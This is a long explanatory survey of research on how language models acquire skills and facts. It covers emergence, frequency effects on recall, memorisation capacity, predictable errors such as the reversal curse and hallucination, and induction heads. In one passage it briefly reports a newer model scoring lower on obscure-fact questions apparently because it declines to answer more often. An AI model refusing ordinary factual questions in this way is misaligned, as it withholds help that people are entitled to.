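If usefulness sets the order of learning, models trained on similar text should acquire skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), using ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave checkpoints of each model 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it, and noted when the model first got more than 80% right on each task.

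The orders were very similar. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and was never below 0.64. Copying came early, followed by changing letter case, then word forms such as plurals, and then translation. Two models from the same developers, Amber and Crystal, had a correlation of 0.87 even though Crystal's data contained far more code.

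These results fit the prediction but don't show that usefulness determines the order of learning. Copying is easier than translating, so almost any method of learning would probably master it first. Liu and colleagues also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so the correlation partly reflects agreement about which tasks are too hard. The correlations dropped substantially when they instead recorded how early a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suggest this is because a weak model can reach that fraction of a poor score very early.

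The study also found that skills build on one another, whereas the skills model treats them as independent. Some tasks combined two simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in 3 before both. Different models may therefore learn skills in a shared order partly because the tasks have the same structure whatever text a developer uses.

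### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. If so, a developer could use scaling laws to forecast a smooth fall in loss and still fail to foresee a jump in what the model can do.

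In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
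| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a model that improves steadily on each token seems to have no ability for a long time and then gain it quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of these jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing suitable metrics.

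Later work accepted that metrics matter but disputed that they explain every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that jumps remain in Schaeffer and colleagues' own results on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) objects that a smooth metric can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the task. One such metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75, though it ignores the question just as the first does. Du and colleagues argue that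 the metric should measure whether a model can tell the right option from the wrong ones, and they still find jumps when it does.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes work by Okawa and colleagues in which an ability depends on several skills that each improve smoothly. The ability still appears suddenly because the chances of success multiply, as in the table. The jump is real for someone who needs the whole answer, though a more detailed measure might have given warning of it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) still described the relationship between sudden abilities and smooth scaling laws as unsettled.

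Du and colleagues also proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models have it only when their pretraining loss is below a certain threshold. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should then gain the ability at about the same loss. This would be another way for rival developers to arrive at similar abilities, since their models could cross the same thresholds with quite different sizes and amounts of data. The idea is hard to check on commercial models because losses measured on different texts and with different tokens aren't directly comparable. Researchers have since fitted laws that relate the loss on one dataset to that on another.

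## Which facts a model stores, and how many (from 2019)

The loss on a corpus is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't show which facts a model has learned. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested for individual facts by turning them into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They had each model rank about 21,000 possible words, and counted a fact as known if the right word came first.

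The best model was Google's BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next word. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations, where items on either side can have several matches.

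The 32.3% could understate how many facts the model stores. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern for each relation, and a model that fails with one wording may succeed with another. Jiang and colleagues raised BERT's scores significantly by using a more varied set of prompts, according to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021).

This figure could also be too high, because some answers are easy to guess. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. Names also provide clues. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT's top five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but the name alone suggests an Italian city. A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), cites evidence that BERT used such shortcuts, and that its accuracy fell sharply when researchers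 added negations or irrelevant words to the prompts. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) made such changes, using prompts like "Talk? Birds can ___".

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Looking at a model's training text is a better way to find out where its answers come from. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used software to identify the people, places and things in each document across 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

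BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its pretraining data had about 10 relevant documents per question, and over 55% when it had about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, going from 10 documents to 20 raises accuracy as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

The counts are rough. When the team checked 300 of the matching documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Even so, counting documents with both names predicted accuracy better than counting documents with one. Among questions whose two names rarely appeared together, the document count for just one name had no correlation with accuracy.

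People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many relevant documents, and hardly at all on questions that had few, where the model was already doing badly. This is good evidence that the model could answer the questions because it had trained on those documents, although the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the reduced training would have lowered the second model's scores a little anyway.

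How often each fact appears in the training data matters separately, so a model may not know much about a famous subject. Nearly every text about a famous bridge includes its name, for example, but few mention the year it opened. In the preprint *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested about 200 models on 1,400 questions ranging from easy to very obscure. For prominent institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

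Larger models know more rare facts, but the gains are slow. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. That is millions of times larger than any model they tested, so the exact figure means little. Supplying the relevant Wikipedia paragraph with the question worked far better than increasing model size.

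### Learning and forgetting during training

Researchers can follow facts through training when a model's checkpoints and data are public. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* for OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, using 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In English, the model got about 80% of the facts right after 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the next 1.5 trillion. Near the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93.

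That correlation describes averages, and frequency is less useful for predicting whether the model will recall a single fact. The best simple rule for English predicted success whenever the subject and answer appeared together in at least 108 documents. It was right for 82% of facts, but the model recalled about 80% of them, so predicting success every time would have done nearly as well.

In languages other than English, OLMo got many facts right that were rare in its corpus, including 209 in Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these successes to transfer from English. They found that the model's representations of these questions were closer to their English versions than its representations of the rare questions it got wrong were to theirs. However, the successes were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, which are the easiest to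 guess, so transfer probably doesn't explain all of them.

Searching training data for names misses many mentions of a fact, because an article about the Buffalo Bills may call them "the team". It can also return false matches, because "Buffalo" may mean the city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (*LMEnt*, 2025) labelled indirect and ambiguous mentions throughout the English Wikipedia and trained 12 models on it, the largest with 1 billion parameters. They could then look up which training steps contained a fact and test a model on it before and after those steps.

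Their largest model forgot facts as well as learning them. Between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, it learned 8% of the facts that it saw 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2% of those that it saw over 1,000 times. It both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones, with a larger net gain for the frequent facts. The higher rate of forgetting may be partly because a model can only forget facts it has stored, and it stores more of the frequent ones.

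A fact counts as "forgotten" here if the model's answer changed from right to wrong, though the model may still have stored the fact. Gottesman and colleagues also gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". It repeated the false answer more often for facts on which its answers had switched between right and wrong during training. This suggests that many forgotten facts were weakly stored, so that a small change in the parameters was enough to alter the answer.

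The model learned the most facts in the last interval. This is compatible with OLMo's English recall levelling off early, because these models saw at most 21.6 billion tokens, about a tenth of what OLMo had seen when its recall levelled off.

### How frequency affects the stored form

Frequency also affects how a model represents a fact. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a representation s of "Miles Davis" partway through, and a final representation o from which it predicts "trumpet". Many complicated steps lie between them. For some relations, however, a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

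o ≈ Ws + b

The same table of numbers, W, and list of numbers, b, work for almost every musician and instrument. This resembles the word2vec analogies, in which one vector difference roughly captured a relation between many pairs of words.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated W and b for each of 25 relations from eight examples. They tested the formula by using it to calculate edits to the model's representations, such as a change to "Miles Davis" that would make the model predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of a relation's edits that worked had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining data.

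Edits worked at least 90% of the time once pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held whether the OLMo models reached that number early or late in training. But a model can recall facts without this simple structure. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits for that relation worked 44% of the time, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples.

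Merullo and colleagues tested whether a model can be used to estimate how often terms appeared in its training corpus. They trained a program on OLMo to predict a term's frequency from how well the formula worked, then applied it to GPT-J, which had a different corpus. Its estimates for the objects of the facts were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

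Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus. The method estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on the closed models whose training summaries are vague.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

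The number of facts that a model can hold depends on its size. To measure this, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, the number of bits per person is

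log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) = 47.6

Each person also had a city of work, but that followed from the employer and added nothing.

Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately a model recalled these details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, or 24 parameters for each person. The limit was almost the same for several model designs and for models with parameters rounded to 8 bits. Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach it, though the wording could differ every time. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter.

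When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Starting every useful passage with a marker, such as the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned which source was worth remembering, although nobody had labelled it as useful.

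Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. With 1,024 possible tokens, an untrained model has a loss of 10 bits on each token. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, its loss is 1 bit, so it has stored 9 bits about that token. As the datasets grew, the total stored by each model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits for each of its parameters.

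Morris and colleagues counted all the information a model stored about random sequences, whether or not anyone could use it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that the model could retrieve from a person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn enough English to recognise the same fact in different sentences. The training method matters too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar approach to Morris and colleagues, with random labels, but reported only 0.78 bits per parameter. That figure describes what those particular models achieved and isn't an upper limit.

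For a model with 7 billion parameters, the results of the two main studies would mean the following. The last column ignores the space needed for people's names:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Size | Invented biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random text | 3.6 | 25.2 billion | 3.2 GB | n/a |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion | 1.8 GB | 294 million |
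| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion | 0.9 GB | 147 million |
| Facts seen 100 times, with seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 0.35 billion | 0.04 GB | 7 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model could in principle store all of it, but only after about 1,000 exposures to every fact, including the most obscure. Gottesman and colleagues trained models only on Wikipedia, and these correctly answered just 7.4% of a set of mostly obscure questions based on it. They scored 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. Too little repetition therefore seems to limit real models well before they run out of space.

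### Word-for-word recall

Developers now train models on far more text than those models could memorise. If a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have room for only about one bit per 600 tokens. Models can still reproduce some passages exactly.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) measured memorisation using 100,000 passages from the Pile, each between 100 and 1,000 tokens long. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly. The test undercounts memorisation slightly, because a model fails if it continues with a different training passage that begins the same way.

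Larger models reproduced more passages, and passages repeated in the corpus were more likely to be reproduced. Exact recall was much rarer in this random sample than in another that the team had balanced to include more passages with many copies in the corpus. A long text that websites copy repeatedly, such as a software licence, is therefore much easier to extract than one that appears only once.

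Longer prompts also helped, probably because they make it clearer which passage comes next. But part of the effect arises because some text can be predicted without memorisation once enough of it is visible. GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile, also completed some passages exactly, and did so nearly twice as often with 950 tokens of prompt as with 50.

In experiments with small models, *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that models with more layers memorised more, while models trained on more data memorised less. This is what one would expect if the data compete for limited capacity. Facts have an advantage over particular passages, because many differently worded documents can reinforce the same fact, while only exact or near-exact copies reinforce a passage.

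### Whether different models know the same facts

If recall depends mainly on frequency and model size, models of similar size should recall the same common facts and fail to recall the same rare ones, as long as the facts' frequencies are similar across their training corpora. The frequencies do seem similar. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in five corpora, including the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia. The rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, even though different teams had collected the corpora in different ways.

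An example shows how much agreement this could produce. Suppose a test asks about 500 common facts, each of which a model has a 90% chance of knowing, and 500 rare ones, each with a 10% chance. Two models trained separately will each get about half the questions right. Both will know about 410 of the facts and neither will know another 410 or so, so they will match on about 82% of the questions. Two models that also got half the questions right, but whose knowledge was unrelated, would match on about 50%.

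Most of the shared gaps in this example are unavoidable, because if two models each know only 50 of the 500 rare facts, there must be at least 400 that neither knows. A stricter test is whether they know the same rare facts. They would have about 5 in common by chance, so a much larger overlap would suggest that a few rare facts are easier for both models to learn.

Gottesman and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that how well other developers' models recalled a fact was also related to how often its subject and answer appeared together in Wikipedia, although those models had trained on much broader corpora.

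There is stronger evidence that models of similar size know a similar number of facts. Li tested the factual knowledge of 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explained 91% of the variation in their scores, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Within the margin of error, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that requires more reasoning, scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

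The benefit of size also depended on how obscure the facts were. Each tenfold increase in size added about 30 points on moderately obscure questions but only 2 on the most obscure. Gottesman and colleagues found that their larger models were better at facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better at rarer ones.

For each pair of models, Li also divided the number of obscure facts both could recall by the number at least one could recall. Among 15 leading models, this fraction was higher for pairs from the same company than for pairs from different companies. Across all the models, though, the ranges for the two kinds of pair largely overlapped, so two models developed separately could share as many obscure facts as two from one company. That fits the prediction, but some of the shared facts were ones that almost every leading model could recall.

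The way Li chose the questions is a bigger problem. Li sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing strength, and dropped about 15% of the questions because a weaker model knew the answer and a stronger one didn't. Li considered these questions probably ambiguous, and some surely are. But they would also be the strongest evidence against the idea that models learn facts in the same order. A fairer test would choose questions without looking at which models can answer them.

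Post-training can also hide what a model knows. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, while the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, and Li thinks the main reason is that the newer model declines to answer more often. When two models from different companies both answered an obscure question wrongly, they gave the same invented answer only about 2% of the time on average.

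## Errors that can be predicted from the data (from 2021)

A model can give a wrong answer even when its training text contains the information it needs. The text may repeat a false claim more often than the true one, or the correct answer may be an unlikely sequence of words. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, reviewed more than 250 studies and argued that many weaknesses of language models are cases of applying textual patterns too widely or too narrowly. If so, someone who knows the corpus should be able to predict some of a model's mistakes. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of error.

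### Repeated misconceptions

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely given the training text. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

TruthfulQA (2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, avoided false statements on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures are high partly because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

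Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was trained on the Pile, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This is partly because small models gave less informative answers. For example, the smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question by saying that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give vague answers.

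GPT-3's score is hard to interpret because the team dropped questions that the model consistently answered correctly and kept 437 others. However, GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, and the team didn't use it to choose questions. They also changed one to three words in each question to produce ordinary trivia questions of the same form, and the larger models did better on these. This is good evidence that the misconceptions, not the style of the questions, caused the trend.

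Making a model bigger helps it match its training text more closely, so greater size can't be relied on to remove errors in that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which reinforcement learning and other post-training methods made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The 2021 scores are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots, which have had much more post-training than GPT-3 had.

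### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-J was better at arithmetic with numbers that were more common in its pretraining data, the Pile. They showed the model two solved examples, then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. It got 36% right on average, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. Its accuracy at multiplying by 23 and by 24 differed by more than 20 points, although a person who can do one can also do the other. On addition, it averaged 88% and the gap between those tenths was 17 points.

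GPT-J had seen even the rarer numbers millions of times in the Pile, but it may have seen fewer multiplications that used them. The accuracy gap rose to 90 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. This would make sense if GPT-J partly recalled products instead of calculating them.

They didn't claim that frequency caused the difference. It could also be that many common numbers are round, and it is easier to multiply by 20 than by 23. The gap also disappeared on the easiest task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Given eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right. A model that can run a calculator or a short program avoids the problem, because either tool works equally well for 23 and 24.

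### Correct answers that look unlikely

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding one requires no judgement about what the writer probably meant, because every coded message has exactly one correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, nevertheless predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a shift of 13, which people use in online forums to hide puzzle hints, with three sets of sentences:

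| Probability of the answer | Source | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | A news site | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | The same sentences with some words replaced by unlikely ones | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low | The medium sentences with all but the first and last words shuffled | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. The coded versions were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference in accuracy must come from how probable the decoded sentences were.

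Bayes' rule explains why this happens:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, P(code | answer) is zero for every answer but one, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is. A model that knows the cipher imperfectly gives several answers some chance, so P(answer) affects the result. In one test, McCoy and colleagues changed a single word so that the correct answer ended with "a bridge of their owl". The code for "owl" is "bjy", and for "own" it is "bja". If a model treats "bjy" as 20 times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own", but has learned that "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end this sentence, it will favour "own" by 50 to 1. GPT-4 wrote "own", and across all the altered sentences both models produced the ordinary word more often than the correct one.

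When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher, its answers had little to do with the encoded text. Given one sentence whose letters had been shifted 10 places in the alphabet, it answered with the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

How often people use a cipher also mattered. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in the web corpus C4. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the ordinary sentences with each of these shifts, and less than 3% with any other. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, so it clearly hadn't learned a general method. Other tasks showed the same pattern:

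| Task | GPT-4 | Variant | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | In reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | In descending order | 80% |

The first three variants are much rarer than the standard tasks. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, for instance, is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row shows that sorting backwards isn't hard in itself. Ascending and descending order appear in C4 about equally often, whereas alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

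In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues, the same team, tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its step-by-step reasoning. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, but some of the gap between them returned when the team made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i". It still did much better when the answer was probable text, decoding 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

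Reasoning therefore greatly reduced these errors, but they still depended on probability. The evidence is two years old. Current models may decode such short sentences almost perfectly, and if so, only harder ciphers could show whether the effect remains. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run code, which doesn't favour likely sentences.

### Facts learned in one direction

Training a model on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his, but it doesn't directly make his name more likely after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) whether models learn the reverse anyway.

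Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, with the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts it had learned with the name first, it never produced the right name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

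Larger models did no better. It also didn't help to reword each fact 30 times, or to add other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. But models can easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they can apply the logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training changes the model's representation of the first name to include information about what follows. This doesn't require a matching change to the representation of the second name.

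The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had identified, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This gap may partly reflect the training text, since far more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother, but the researchers couldn't inspect that text. GPT-4's post-training might also have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama base models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

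Changing the training task can help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns to fill in gaps using the text around them, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. The paper's new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, so the example above would also appear as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". With the same computing power, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones.

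More text helps only if it states the fact in the other order, and Golovneva and colleagues say the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare. A search tool is a simpler solution, because once the relevant sentence is in the prompt, the model can use the fact in either direction.

### Invented answers and facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a base model will invent facts like a stranger's birthday, which can't be inferred from the person's name, even if everything in its corpus is true. Their answer relies on the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

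Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the corpus. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. The next birthday statement from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the corpus.

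To see this in general, let pᵢ be the probability that a statement gives fact i. Among n statements, the expected share that give a fact appearing only once is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

This is also the probability that a statement gives a fact that didn't appear in the previous n − 1.

About 20% of the birthday statements from a base model that matches the source will therefore be about people whose birthdays are missing from its corpus. The model can only guess among 365 dates, so it will be wrong in 364 out of 365 of these cases, or 19.9% of the time overall. The same error rate applies to its answers to questions if they mention people as often as the source does and the model always gives a date. These errors come only from the missing birthdays. The model may have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, and if it hasn't, it will make even more errors.

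The argument assumes that the documents are independent and contain no errors, that each has at most one such fact, and that claims absent from the corpus are, on average, equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which means that the claims it generates with a given probability are, taken together, about that common in real text. A model with the lowest possible loss would be calibrated, because its probabilities would match the text exactly.

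With at least 99% probability, Kalai and Vempala show, the rate of invented facts is at least

share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

For the birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the last is 0.22. Subtracting both from 0.20 gives a negative number, so the formula guarantees nothing here, although 20% is still a sensible estimate. The formula is more useful for claims with an enormous number of false versions, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts, the formula also guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough.

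The 2025 paper has a version that suits birthdays better. It starts from the easier task of judging whether a statement is true, on a test set of half true statements and half random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will misjudge about half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong. The correction for the number of possible false dates is now below 1%.

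Neither paper shows that every kind of invented answer is inevitable. Published articles usually appear in many places online, so the argument doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause. The argument also doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

A model can also avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but its output then no longer matches the corpus, because few people mention someone's birthday only to say that they don't know it. Post-training can teach a model to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer loses no points, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above c/(1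 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3.

When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, none of them in the right season. More reasoning can't reveal a birthday that the model never learned, although it might help the model detect that it is guessing. A larger corpus would contain some of the missing birthdays but would also add new people mentioned only once. Looking the answer up is more reliable, if someone has published it.

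### When two models make the same mistake

Two models trained on similar text will tend to fail to learn the same people's birthdays, but they won't necessarily give the same wrong dates. If each model's answers are spread evenly over the 364 wrong dates, they will match only 0.3% of the time. They will match more often only if they share a default answer. For example, if each answers "1 January" a fifth of the time when it hasn't learned the birthday, that alone makes them match 4% of the time.

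Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, each with a different year and university. The result covers only one question, but it fits Li's finding that models from different companies rarely invent the same answer to an obscure question.

With misconceptions, the training text often contains the specific wrong answer a model will give. Any model trained on enough text about broken mirrors could say that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck. Models decoding ciphers should also make some identical mistakes, since every model trained on English will learn that "own" is a more likely ending than "owl". A model that can't reverse a fact has no particular wrong name to give, unless it chooses someone famous. For arithmetic, the frequency of numbers helps predict which problems a model will get wrong, but not which wrong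 answers it will give.

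## Abilities that are not copied text (from 2022)

If a prompt defines an invented word, a language model can often use that word correctly a few sentences later. The word isn't in the training data, so the model must get its meaning from the prompt. This is an example of in-context learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous in 2020. In 2022, researchers described a mechanism that explains at least part of it.

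### Copying from earlier in the prompt

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads, which are parts of a transformer, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head compares the current position in the text with every earlier position, gives each earlier position a weight, and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Each layer of the transformer has several heads, which can use the results of earlier layers.

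Suppose that a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, two heads can predict "Dursley" together:

1. At every position, a head in an early layer copies in information about the token just before. The representation at "Dursley" now includes the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for positions that came just after "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and gives it a high weight.
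3. The later head copies "Dursley" and raises its score as the next token.

The weights come from a softmax, so one good match can get most of the weight. If "Dursley" has a match score of 6 and 99 other positions each have a score of 0, "Dursley" gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 99), or about 80% of the weight.

Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. Given a sequence A B … A, it predicts B. It works for any two tokens, even if they never occur together in the training data, whereas an n-gram model needs to have counted the pair. Induction heads can also cause mistakes. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

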